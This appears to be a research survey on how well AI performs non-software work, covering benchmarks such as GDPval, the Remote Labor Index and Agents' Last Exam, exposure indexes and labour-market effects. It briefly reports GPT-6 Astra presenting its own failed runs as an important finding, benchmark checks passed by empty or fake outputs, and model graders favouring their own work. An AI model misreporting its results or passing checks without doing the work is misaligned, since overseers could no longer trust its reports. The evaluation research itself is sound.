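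Tolan and colleagues measured the amount of research in each area instead of AI performance, because progress on different benchmarks is hard to compare. Some of the abilities that attracted the most research, such as processing images and sound, matter for relatively little of the work in advanced economies. Gulati (2025), in *Benchmarking the Future of Work*, does use benchmark progress, linking it to the 52 abilities that O*NET rates for every occupation to produce an index of each occupation's exposure to AI. Researchers can update the index as scores rise.

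In its simplest form an index like this is a weighted average:

occupation score = sum of (importance of each ability × AI's score on it) ÷ sum of the importances

An average can hide a low score on the one ability that decides whether AI can do the job. If an occupation needs ten abilities equally, and AI scores 0.95 on nine of them and zero on the tenth, its average for the occupation is still 0.86.

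The scores also extend test results to work the tests don't measure. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* gives AI 0.95 for written comprehension, citing a score of about 87% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. Because paralegals depend heavily on written comprehension, the exam result counts toward AI's ability to do their work, including noticing what the other side has left out of a contract.

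That inference is reasonable for people, because someone who reads exam passages well can usually read contracts well too. Epoch's "deep" and "contingent" worlds differ on whether it holds for AI models. An ability index assumes the deep world, so it can't be evidence that gains in software carry over to other occupations. It is closer to a forecast of what would happen if they did.

### Writing tests from O*NET's own tasks

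Another way to fill the gaps is to write a test for each of O*NET's task statements. A language model can write the tests, as del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler showed in *Self-building benchmarks* (2025). They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet list the materials and software that a candidate would need for each of 2,058 core tasks from business and finance, computing, and management occupations. Only 149 tasks (7.2%) needed nothing beyond text and data and suited a remote practical exam. The share was lowest in computing, at 3.9%.

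For each of these tasks, a model wrote an exam consisting of an overview, instructions, made-up materials, an answer format, an answer key and a scoring program. The researchers threw out exams that made no sense or whose answer key didn't get full marks from the scoring program. Claude produced a valid exam for 83% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 78% and o3 for 16%.

Thirteen models took the exams, and the best had median scores of 76 to 79 out of 100. The average score rose from 40.5 for 2024 models to 66.5 for 2025 models, but about two-thirds of that gain came from submitting work that the program could grade. About a third of the 2024 models' submissions were unusable and scored zero, against about 5% of the 2025 models'. Dividing each average by the share of usable submissions gives roughly 62 and 70. GPT-4o, for example, often explained how to do the exam instead of doing it. An employer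 would count that as a failure too, but avoiding it is weak evidence that models had become better at finance.

The models' worst tasks included two from computer programming. They averaged 26% on correcting errors in a program and 17% on revising existing programs, compared with 98% on helping to develop a budget. The programming scores were probably low because the models could not run code during the exam. As with the MIT team's computing tasks, the test's set-up seems to have mattered more than the occupation.

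Exams written by a model may also favor that model. On the 13 tasks for which all three models wrote a valid exam, o3 scored 43 on its own exams, while Claude scored 26 and Gemini 21. But o3 also did slightly better than Claude on Claude's exams, so the bias seems limited.

Newer tests let the agents use tools. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) tested the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on almost 5,000 generated workplace scenarios from nine occupations. Kimi averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the intended steps but made only about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. It also wrote the scenarios and simulated the software tools, so its misunderstandings could have gone unnoticed. The scenarios cover 130 tasks, about 0.7% of those in the O*NET database.

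*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) tests professional knowledge instead of whole tasks, using 480 questions from regulators, licensing bodies and professional associations. One question is what a vet should do about the concentration of anesthetic gas during surgery on a large animal. The best models answered about 60% of the questions correctly without looking anything up. They did best on healthcare, at around 78%, and scored only about 40% on office and administrative support.

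ORQA covers all 21 of its broad occupational groups but has only about four questions for each of its 116 occupations. GPT-5.4's score of zero for actuaries may therefore be based on only a few questions. Models rank in nearly the same order on ORQA as on GDPval (correlation 0.90), but this doesn't show how good they are in any one occupation or how fast they are improving.

Industry experts can also write the tasks, though this costs more. More than 250 of them helped build *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which uses the government's occupational categories to define 55 fields of non-physical work. It includes only tasks with verifiable outcomes, so a benchmark can cover many occupations and still leave out most of the tasks in them that require judgment.

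### Matching each score to a claim

More tests won't help if people read too much into the scores. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes that benchmark designers publish a one-page record of four things, so that readers can see which claims about work a score supports. In the table's example, from the software benchmark APEX-SWE, a model has to write a program that uploads a file of users to a storage service.

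| Field | What it records | The APEX-SWE task |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | The kind of work, from a list of 18 that the team derived from O*NET | Carrying out a procedure and keeping records |
| Tested setting | The materials, tools, role and starting point | The file of users, login details and a simulated storage service |
| Required work product | What the next person or system needs | A working program and an uploaded copy of the file |
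| Evaluated result | What the score actually checks | The program runs and puts a non-empty file in the right format in the right place |

No test compares the uploaded users with the original file. The team wrote three bad versions of the program, one that uploaded five made-up users, one that uploaded only the first row and one that scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests, but adding one check made them fail. The team also read the test code for all 25 of the benchmark's public tasks of this type and concluded that in 13 of them a model could get the content wrong and still pass. In one, a program passes all 14 tests by uploading an empty table, without ever accessing the customer-support system it is meant to archive.

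As in METR's review of agents' code for open-source projects, passing the tests didn't mean the work was usable. Gaps like these also affect the mapping study because GPT-5 labeled tasks from their instructions, so the upload task would count as covering record-keeping even though the tests never check the records. If coverage counted only the activities the tests check, it would presumably be well below 85.4%.

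Hua and colleagues distinguish faults in a benchmark from limits on what its scores can show. If the instructions or the benchmark's own claims require something that the score ignores, that is a fault, and the designers should add a check or claim less. If the requirement comes only from the wider job, the score is still valid but supports a narrower claim. In one GDPval task, the model must design a tool for assessing the risk of giving an applicant a federal grant. A real grants office would also need sign-off and an audit trail, which the task doesn't require. A good score is therefore evidence that the model can produce the tool, but doesn't show that it can manage grants.

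The detailed analysis covers only one task from GDPval and one from OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark of questions about Treasury documents. Nobody has yet compared designers who fill in the record with designers who don't. But the four fields show what a test of paralegal research would need that METR's software tasks lack. The setting would include a client and a supervising lawyer, the product would be a memo the lawyer can rely on, and an expert would have to score it.

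## Results on complete pieces of work outside software

Few tests of legal work meet those conditions, but several grade finished work from many occupations, such as reports, spreadsheets, building plans and edited audio, by comparing it with what a professional produced. AI does about as well on self-contained office documents as would be expected from its software time horizon. It does far worse on longer and more visual work, though it has improved about as fast on paid freelance projects as on software.

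### How the tests grade finished work

OpenAI chose the 44 occupations in its *GDPval* test (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector it took the occupations with the largest total wages, leaving out any in which less than 60% of the work was digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and at least three reviewers checked each task. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes one of these, in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a price quote. The model gets the request and a spreadsheet of prices, has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and delivers an Excel file.

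Graders from the same occupation compared the model's file with one that a professional made, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's answers sometimes included the model's name.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from work that clients had paid for. They bought past projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 after several rounds of review. The projects include product designs, architectural plans, games, animations and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce everything the client asked for. Three people then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. They agreed 94% of the time.

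*Agents' Last Exam*, from a team at Berkeley, contains 1,490 tasks collected by asking experts for past projects that had taken them days or weeks. An agent works on a remote computer with the professional software installed, and scripts compare its output with the expert's. On many tasks, output that fails a preliminary check scores zero. A program for a cutting machine, for example, scores zero if the tool would hit something, however accurate the rest of its path is.

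| Test | Tasks used for scoring | Human time | Who grades | What counts as success | Best score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | Median 5 hours | Professionals in the occupation | As good as an expert's work, or better | 47.6% |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | Median 11.5 hours | Trained evaluators | A client would accept it in place of the freelancer's work | 2.5% |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 150 | Hours to weeks | Mostly scripts | Full marks | 24.0% |

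Epoch AI tests models on its own employees' work. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over several regular tasks to the best agents of early 2026, which failed all of them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch also ran a larger test, giving six models 11 tasks such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch grades the results by hand against the standards it sets for employees.

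### First and latest scores

On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the models tested, matching or beating the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's own models improved from 12.5% for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 39.0% for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude did best on files where layout mattered, such as slides and spreadsheets, while GPT-5 did best on plain text and accurate calculation. Patwardhan and colleagues tested no models released after August 2025.

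The first Remote Labor Index scores were so low that a single project could noticeably change them. The AI agent Manus scored 2.5%, or six projects out of 240, and GPT-5 scored 1.7%, or four. Evaluators described 46% of the agents' work as poor quality and 36% as incomplete, and 18% included corrupted or unusable files. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image making, report writing and interactive charts.

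A year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

*Agents' Last Exam*, published in June 2026, divides its tasks into three tiers of difficulty. The best entrant, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, got full marks on 38% of the 67 easiest tasks, 23% of the 55 in the middle tier and none of the 38 hardest. Most other combinations of model and agent software also passed none of the hardest tasks, and four passed one each.

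*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of Epoch's standards. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style.

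The November round included newer models. According to Hong, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. No model met the full standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

No model has fully succeeded at any task in Epoch's set, partly because of how Epoch maintains it. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If it keeps removing the tasks that AI can do, models will always fail the ones that remain.

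### Whether software horizons predict these scores

GPT-5 had a software horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, meaning METR estimated that it would complete half of software tasks of that length. In METR's data, the log-odds of success fall by an average of 0.6 each time task length doubles, which gives a rough prediction of about 34% success on five-hour tasks. GPT-5 scored 39% on the public GDPval tasks, whose median length is five hours.

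That match depends on how long the tasks take. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which studies the economic value of AI per unit of energy, uses new time estimates for the same 220 tasks, with a median of 2.34 hours. At that length, METR's curve would predict about 49%. Professionals' estimates can easily be off. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of work in banking, consulting and corporate law, experts estimated that a sample of 96 tasks would take 1.70 hours on average, but other experts did them from scratch in 1.37 hours. Still, 39% lies between the two predictions, so for self-contained office work the level seems to have carried over reasonably well in 2025.

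AI capabilities measured on software tasks didn't carry over to freelance projects. The table compares GPT-5 with GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months later, using the median length of 11.5 hours for every project. Each model's implied horizon is the one that would produce its score at a slope of 0.6.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Software horizon | 2 hours 17 minutes | About 40 hours |
| Success that METR's curve predicts on an 11.5-hour task | 20% | 75% |
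| Remote Labor Index score | 1.7% | About 21% |
| Horizon implied by that score | 6 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Software horizon ÷ implied horizon | 21 | 16 |

The time horizon on freelance projects was 16 to 21 times shorter than on software, but it grew about as fast, doubling roughly every 2.9 months compared with 3.1 months for software. At that pace, AI performance on freelance projects is a little over a year behind its performance on software. This is probably the best evidence so far, outside software and closely related fields, that the growth rate carries over even when the horizon is much shorter.

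This evidence is fragile, though. GPT-5's score rests on four successful projects. Two more would make its implied horizon about 1.6 times longer, and two fewer about 2.3 times shorter. The two software horizons come from different versions of METR's tests. Allowing for the wide spread of project lengths would widen the gap between the software and freelance horizons to about 45-fold for GPT-5 and 23-fold for Astra, which would mean the freelance horizon grew faster than the software one. Nobody has published the slope for these projects. With a slope of 1.0 instead of 0.6, the freelance horizon would have doubled only about every five months.

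On GDPval, the log-odds of a model matching or beating a professional rose by about 1.2 a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5. This is somewhat slower than the corresponding rate of 1.5 for software at the 2024 doubling time, but faster than the 0.41 for the MIT team's text work. GDPval tasks involve files and tools, so they resemble METR's tasks more than the MIT assignments do.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, but it is hard to estimate the slope from their chart. The results from *Agents' Last Exam* are consistent with METR's slope, in which the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, but only 23.3% on the Linux-only part of *Agents' Last Exam*. At METR's slope, tasks about 23 times longer would explain the difference.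 That is plausible, since people need minutes to hours for Terminal-Bench tasks and hours to weeks for the exam's. The gap therefore doesn't have to mean that skills failed to transfer.

### Whether the same models come out ahead

If software skill carried over directly, models with similar software scores should do about equally well on other work, and some do. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were three points apart on software in Lee's figures, and both met 65% of Epoch's standards. Mantell and Stewart reported that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on Epoch's general index in October, and the two scored about the same on the Remote Labor Index.

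The index also predicted the jump to Fable 5.2 well. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2 a score of 174, eight points above Lee's figure for Astra. By Epoch's five-point rule that is 1.6 doublings, and the rise from 21% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index implies the same number. Both conversions are rough, so the agreement is partly luck.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra nearly tie on the index but were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. With about 11 tasks, one or two bad results can shift an average by several points, though probably not by 17. The two models seem to differ in something the index's benchmarks don't measure, perhaps judgment about what matters in a piece of research.

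For a third comparison, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they call it bad at software engineering. This would be very unlikely if other skills simply followed from software skill. The order of leading models has also changed in professional services. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* leaderboard for APEX-Agents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5%, Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 68.6%, nearly the reverse of their order by price and size. Each score has a margin of error of almost five points, so only the difference between the first and third looks real, and only barely.

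Software scores are a good guide to which generation of models will do better on other work, but a poor one for choosing between two current competing models.

The ranking of occupations varies even more from test to test. On *Agents' Last Exam*, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 55% to 85% on computational mathematics and on agriculture and the environment, around 50% to 55% on business and law, and less than 25% on education. Legal work ranked near the top half on this test but last in the workers' ratings that the MIT team collected. In GDPval, the best models came closest to matching professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade.

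Two models from competing companies had nearly the same strengths on one test, but the ranking of fields changed from test to test. The choice of tasks for each field therefore probably affects the ranking more than the field itself does, so a law firm can't conclude much from where "legal" ranks on any one list. *Agents' Last Exam* attributes the two models' similar strengths partly to training, which gives models much more practice with tools in fields close to programming.

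### Computer programs and robots

Most office workers spend the day in programs with menus and buttons, and METR found in 2025 that AI was furthest behind at operating such programs. OpenAI's results on OSWorld 2.0 show its recent models becoming faster and more accurate.

On whole projects, agents often avoid graphical programs. About a third of the public tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* list a graphical program as the main tool, but agents mostly write scripts instead. GPT-5 finished four projects in the Remote Labor Index when it worked through typed commands and two when it operated a computer through the screen. Scripts are a good way around agents' difficulty with graphical programs if the client needs only the output. They work less well if someone else has to open and edit the work, for example to change a drawing in an architect's usual software.

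The Berkeley team attributed about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, so operating the software may no longer be the main obstacle. The team concludes that the models lack knowledge of the field and that they fall back on improvised scripts for the same reason.

Physical work differs even more from METR's tests. Language models are quickly getting better at controlling robots, but their success depends heavily on how they do it. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly fail when they have to move the joints themselves, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. Even the best models couldn't control a humanoid robot without such a controller. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay by an MIT researcher, adds that language models are slow between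 commands and may be less reliable than conventional robot software, which matters most where a mistake could hurt someone. The researcher expects that these limits can be overcome.

Developers improve the controllers differently, by having a person steer a robot through a task hundreds of times and training a model on the recordings. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of hard tasks says he badly underestimated this method. Robots beat his test within months. After more demonstrations, they could insert a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras, though both tasks had seemed to require a sense of touch.

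Robots are therefore improving fast, but METR's chart is a poor guide to how fast. A model with a longer time horizon on software tasks may plan the loading of a truck better, but how well a robot lifts the cargo depends on how many demonstrations of lifting people have recorded.

### Objections to the scores

Expert grading is slow, so developers are tempted to let models do it. OpenAI trained a model to imitate GDPval's graders, and it agreed with them 66% of the time, while two human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. Even with a gap that small, a model grader can be biased. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, and an error that always favors the same side doesn't average out over many tasks. People graded the GDPval, Remote Labor Index and Epoch results above. The Berkeley team rejects any task that it could score only by asking a model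 whether the result looks correct. When it does need a model to judge something, such as a video clip, it asks narrow yes-or-no questions.

Human graders make mistakes too. If every comparison had a right answer, 71% agreement between graders would mean that each was wrong about 18% of the time. If those errors were random, a model whose work was always worse would still score about 18%. GPT-4o scored 12.5%, so the errors must fall mostly on close calls, where they matter less.

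A more serious problem is that some tests give models context that employees usually have to work out for themselves. GDPval prompts explain what to produce and often where to find the data. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed such guidance, cutting the prompts to an average of 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to figure out the context. The MIT team's assignments supplied even more of what a worker would need. Epoch's tasks require models to gather context for themselves, which may be one reason none met the standard. *Joules-to-GDP* introduces GDPWorks, an extension of GDPval that moves in the same direction. Its 83 tasks in 36 further occupations come with a median of six source files instead of one, and take a median of four hours. The paper's results don't use them yet.

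Freelance projects are not representative of jobs in general. A client has to be able to describe the work in a brief and hand it to a stranger, which excludes much of what makes most jobs hard for AI. Mazeika and colleagues also left out work that requires talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see results, such as improving a website's search ranking. An accountant's or a manager's job involves a lot of all three. On the other hand, design, video and 3D modeling make up far more of the sample than of ordinary office work, and the agents' weakness in these areas lowers their score. A score of 41% could therefore be too high or too low for a given office job.

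The choice of jobs in a test can make freelance work look much easier for AI. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* describes a test in which Upwork gave Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 322 jobs that human freelancers had already completed. Upwork included only fixed-price jobs of kinds that suit automation. The Remote Labor Index used a wider range of projects, some priced at more than $10,000.

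Kan and colleagues make the opposite objection to GDPval and *Agents' Last Exam*. They think fields should not be chosen by their share of GDP or from O*NET, because AI's effects will be concentrated in a few fields where the best models are worth their price. They left out government and real estate for this reason. That makes sense for tracking the best models, but it would bias an estimate of how far AI's skills carry over, since it drops the occupations where they might carry over least.

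Developers can also train for a test. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private and *Agents' Last Exam* publishes only about a tenth of its tasks, so models can't just memorize the answers. GDPval's 220 tasks are public. Even when a test is private, a developer can hire freelancers to produce similar projects for training. The Berkeley team argues that progress in a field tends to speed up once it has a widely used test with checkable results. If so, the fast growth on freelance projects may partly reflect the attention the Remote Labor Index attracted, and AI could be improving more slowly at work that has no such test.

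A pass mark can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a client accepts a project only if it meets all ten requirements, and the agent has the same chance of meeting each one. As that chance rises steadily, the acceptance rate can stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Projects the client accepts |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 86% | 22% |
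| 92% | 43% |
| 98% | 82% |

The Remote Labor Index scores of 2.5%, 21% and 41.3% would then correspond to a rise from about 70% to 92% in the chance of meeting each requirement. Failures on single requirements would fall by almost three-quarters, which is substantial progress but looks less sudden than the rise in scores. Mazeika and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that newer models were clearly getting closer to finishing projects, even though almost none had finished any.

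GDPval scores depend just as much on the pass mark. GPT-5 at least matched the expert in 39% of comparisons. When other experts re-examined the comparisons it had lost, they rated about 29% of its work in them as bad or catastrophic, and the rest as either usable but weaker than the professional's or better. By these ratings, about 82% of all its work was good enough to use.

The stricter measure matters more to an employer who wants to use finished work without checking it. Fable 5.2 met 82% of Epoch's standards. If a task had ten standards and the model met each one independently at that rate, only about one task in seven would meet all ten.

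## From task results to claims about the whole economy

An AI that meets 82% of an employer's standards can still leave something to fix in most tasks, so a high test score is a poor guide to how much of a job the AI could take over. Forecasts for a whole economy require several more inferences.

The simplest forecast extends the line on METR's chart. The best models have a software horizon of about 40 hours. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, in the summer of 2028. Few tasks in any occupation take longer than that, so AI should be able to do most of the economy's work within two years.

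METR's results on software tasks support claims about the whole economy only if tasks in other occupations behave like those software tasks, an AI that can do the tasks can also do the job, employers use it, and using it raises output. The first condition has some support, since AI's time horizon on freelance projects seems to have grown about as fast as its time horizon on software tasks, although it was 16 to 21 times shorter.

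The forecast also assumes that shorter tasks are easier for agents. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) used AI models to judge whether an agent could do each of O\*NET's 18,796 tasks without a person, and the odds were highest for tasks that take about 12 minutes. Many shorter tasks are parts of physical work or a conversation that an agent can't do separately. Longer tasks often include a step that needs someone's judgment or sign-off. On the fitted curve, the odds for an eight-hour task are about a twelfth of those for a 12-minute one. AI models also estimated the task lengths, so the curve is based on model estimates rather than direct measurements. If those estimates are right, a longer horizon won't help agents complete long tasks that require a person's sign-off.

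### Counting hours instead of tasks

Because O\*NET doesn't record how long tasks take, a statement like "AI can do half of a paralegal's tasks" is hard to interpret. Suppose a paralegal's seven working hours look like this:

| Task | Times a day | Time each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 1 | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Drafting documents | 2 | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Calls to clients and witnesses | 8 | 10 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |
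| Filing court papers | 4 | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |

An AI that could do only the paralegal's research and drafting would cover half of the four tasks and 71% of the day. One that could do only the calls and filing would also cover half of the tasks, but 29% of the day. Weighting the tasks by how often they are done is no better, because calls and filing would then make up 80% of the job.

*Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates how people in 876 occupations divide their time among nearly 18,000 tasks. The researchers took each task's frequency from O\*NET's surveys. When they asked a language model how long the tasks take, its answers added up to more hours than people work. So they asked it instead which task takes longer in each pair within an occupation, and used the answers to rank the tasks. A program then searched for durations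 that fit the ranking and fill a seven-hour day, which leaves an hour for breaks and for work that O\*NET doesn't list. In 64% of occupations, no durations fit the whole ranking, so the researchers dropped parts of it, starting with the shortest tasks.

To check the rankings, the team asked 52 workers in five occupations to compare tasks in the same way. The method's order matched the lawyers' on about 79% of task pairs, while a typical lawyer's order matched the lawyers' combined ranking on about 84%. The team didn't time the workers, so the check supports the order of the tasks more than the hours.

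Weighting by time changes which occupations look most affected by AI. By the usual method, AI could greatly speed up 44% of massage therapists' tasks, such as writing treatment plans and keeping records, but those tasks take up only 16% of their time. The share rises from 37% of tasks to 89% of time for actuaries, and from 39% to 91% for judicial law clerks. With time weighting, mostly analytical occupations replace 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations, nine of which are clerical or customer service jobs.

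Weighting tasks by time makes law clerks and other analytical workers look more exposed to AI, because a few long tasks, such as research and drafting, fill most of their day. But if AI's success falls with task length as steeply in these jobs as it does in software, AI will be able to do those long tasks later than the short tasks of a customer service agent.

The available figures on how much working time goes into long tasks come from small samples. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines the 96 longer METR tasks for which METR has measured human times. Three-quarters of them take less than 1.3 hours, but tasks of more than four hours account for 74% of the total time and tasks of more than eight hours for 37%. Among 246 issues that experienced programmers fixed in their own projects, the shares were 32% and 10%. METR designed the first set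 to include hard tasks and asked the programmers for issues of at most two hours, so neither sample shows how programmers generally divide their time, let alone how paralegals do.

Tadepalli uses the first sample to estimate how much work each doubling of the horizon would automate. Beyond four hours, the central estimate is about 60% of the remaining hours, and Tadepalli considers a range of 30% to 73%. Two more doublings would leave people 16% of those hours at the central estimate but almost half at the lowest. The calculation assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. But an agent fails half the time at its 50% horizon, and length made little difference on the MIT team's text tasks.

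### Who counts as exposed

Many claims about how many jobs AI will affect rest on exposure scores, which involve no testing of AI on the work itself. The usual method comes from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, in which GPT-4 rated O\*NET's tasks. A task is exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. It scores one point if a chatbot alone could do this, half a point if the AI would also need additional software or the ability to interpret images, and zero if even that wouldn't be enough. An occupation's score is the weighted average of its tasks' scores.

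The half point is a judgment about how much credit to give software that nobody has built yet, so no data can settle it. Suppose a chatbot could halve the paralegal's drafting time, but would need access to legal databases for the research and to the court's system for the filing, and couldn't help with the calls. The paralegal's score is 0.55 with the usual half point, 0.29 if work that needs extra software gets no credit, and 0.81 if it gets full credit. If "exposed" means a score above 0.5, the paralegal is exposed in two of the three cases.

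*Who Counts as Exposed?*, by a team at MIT, repeats this calculation for the entire US workforce, using both the 2023 ratings and a new index. For the index, seven AI models rated every task, drawing on a 2026 description of what AI can do and on recent news and research. The team then adjusted the index to match recorded use of Claude. The table shows how many millions of Americans work in occupations that score above 0.5.

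| Credit for tasks that need extra software or vision | 2023 ratings | New index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 (usual) | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 45.0 |

For the same AI capabilities, the share of workers exposed under the 2023 ratings ranges from 4% to 57%, depending on how much half-point tasks count. The new index varies less because its models put only 12% to 24% of tasks in that class, compared with 41% in 2023. With those tasks counted at the usual half point, the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 in 2023 to 0.86 in the new index, while the score for general pediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05.

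Even an occupation with a high score would be far from automated. If AI halved the time that massage therapists spend on their exposed tasks, they would save 8% of the day, enough for about 9% more work. Actuaries would save 44%, enough for about 80% more work, but people would still do both jobs.

### Bottlenecks

Time saved on some tasks raises output only as far as the other tasks allow. Computer and Mathematical occupations, which METR's tests represent best, account for 7.6% of US employment. Suppose AI does all of their work for free, and suppose the economy needs software and other work in fixed proportions, the way a car needs one engine and four wheels. If the programmers then sit idle, output doesn't rise at all, because there is no more of the other work to go with the extra software. If they all move into other jobs, those jobs have 100 workers for every 92.4 they had before,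 so output can rise to

1 / 0.924 = 1.082

times its old level, a gain of about 8%. Making programmers merely twice as productive would give a gain of 4%, and making them ten times as productive would give 7.3%.

In reality the proportions can change. When software gets cheaper, a restaurant can replace some of its waiters with an ordering app. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If software becomes 10% cheaper relative to other work, firms use about 10 × σ percent more of it relative to other work. If the proportions are fixed, σ is zero.

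Let s be the share of tasks that AI takes over. Let a be the amount of work that goes into each of those tasks and b the amount that goes into each of the others, both set to 1 today. Then

output = [s × a^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s) × b^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is below 1, the exponent on a is negative, so the first term shrinks to zero as AI's work becomes unlimited. Everybody now works on the remaining tasks, which makes b equal to 1 / (1 − s), and the formula reduces to

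highest possible output = (1 / (1 − s))^(1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli derives this ceiling for AI research, in a model adapted from one that Aghion, Jones and Jones published in 2019 to study AI and economic growth. The same arithmetic applies to an economy if its tasks combine in this way. Tadepalli notes that Korinek and Suh's growth model sets σ at 0.5 and that GATE, a model of AI automation that Erdil and colleagues built at Epoch AI, sets it at 0.61, with a range from 0.17 to 0.83. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of today's output.

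| Share of work that becomes free | σ = 0 (fixed proportions) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6% (Computer and Mathematical) | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.22 |
| 35% | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 |

If software work became free, output could rise by 22% at GATE's central value of σ, and by between 10% and 59% across its range. If σ is 1 or more, the gain has no upper limit, but at exactly 1, a thousandfold increase in software work would raise output by only about 80%. The values of σ come largely from studies of how easily economies replace labor with machinery, which may not be a good guide to how easily they could replace a nurse's work with a programmer's.

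The 35% row roughly matches the share of US tasks that people can do remotely, according to a measure that Epoch AI cites. Going from the first row to the second affects the economy much more than any further progress in software. An economic forecast based on METR's chart therefore depends mostly on how far AI's software gains carry over to other work.

### Use, jobs and output in 2026

Recorded AI use covers far fewer tasks than AI could speed up. Anthropic matches conversations with Claude to O\*NET's tasks, and the MIT exposure team found recorded use on only 7.6% of the tasks it could match (the same figure as the employment share above, by coincidence). Anthropic counts a task only if it appears at least 100 times and the 2023 ratings class it as exposed. The data also leave out every other company's products, including the specialist tools that many lawyers rely on, so true use is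 wider. Claude use is higher in more exposed occupations, with a correlation of about 0.65, but it was lower than the team's exposure index in all 22 broad occupation groups.

Some AI use probably saves little time. Nearly a quarter of the tasks with recorded Claude use counted as unexposed in the team's adjusted index. Most of these tasks include some drafting or record-keeping, but another part of the work takes longest. In a 2025 survey that Epoch AI cites, 27% of respondents had never intentionally used AI at work, and most of those said it wasn't helpful, required or used in their job.

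Large effects should show up in employment, among other places. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) compared US occupations between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026. They had language models rate what AI could do in each occupation at four stages, from before chatbots to today's agents. Occupations whose ratings rose more didn't lose workers overall or have higher unemployment than the others.

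Young workers were an exception. The number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for every 12-point rise in an occupation's exposure, measured on a 100-point scale. The fall was concentrated among young people without a college degree. Unemployment didn't rise among young people who had worked in these occupations, which suggests that employers were hiring fewer young people rather than laying more off. College graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations.

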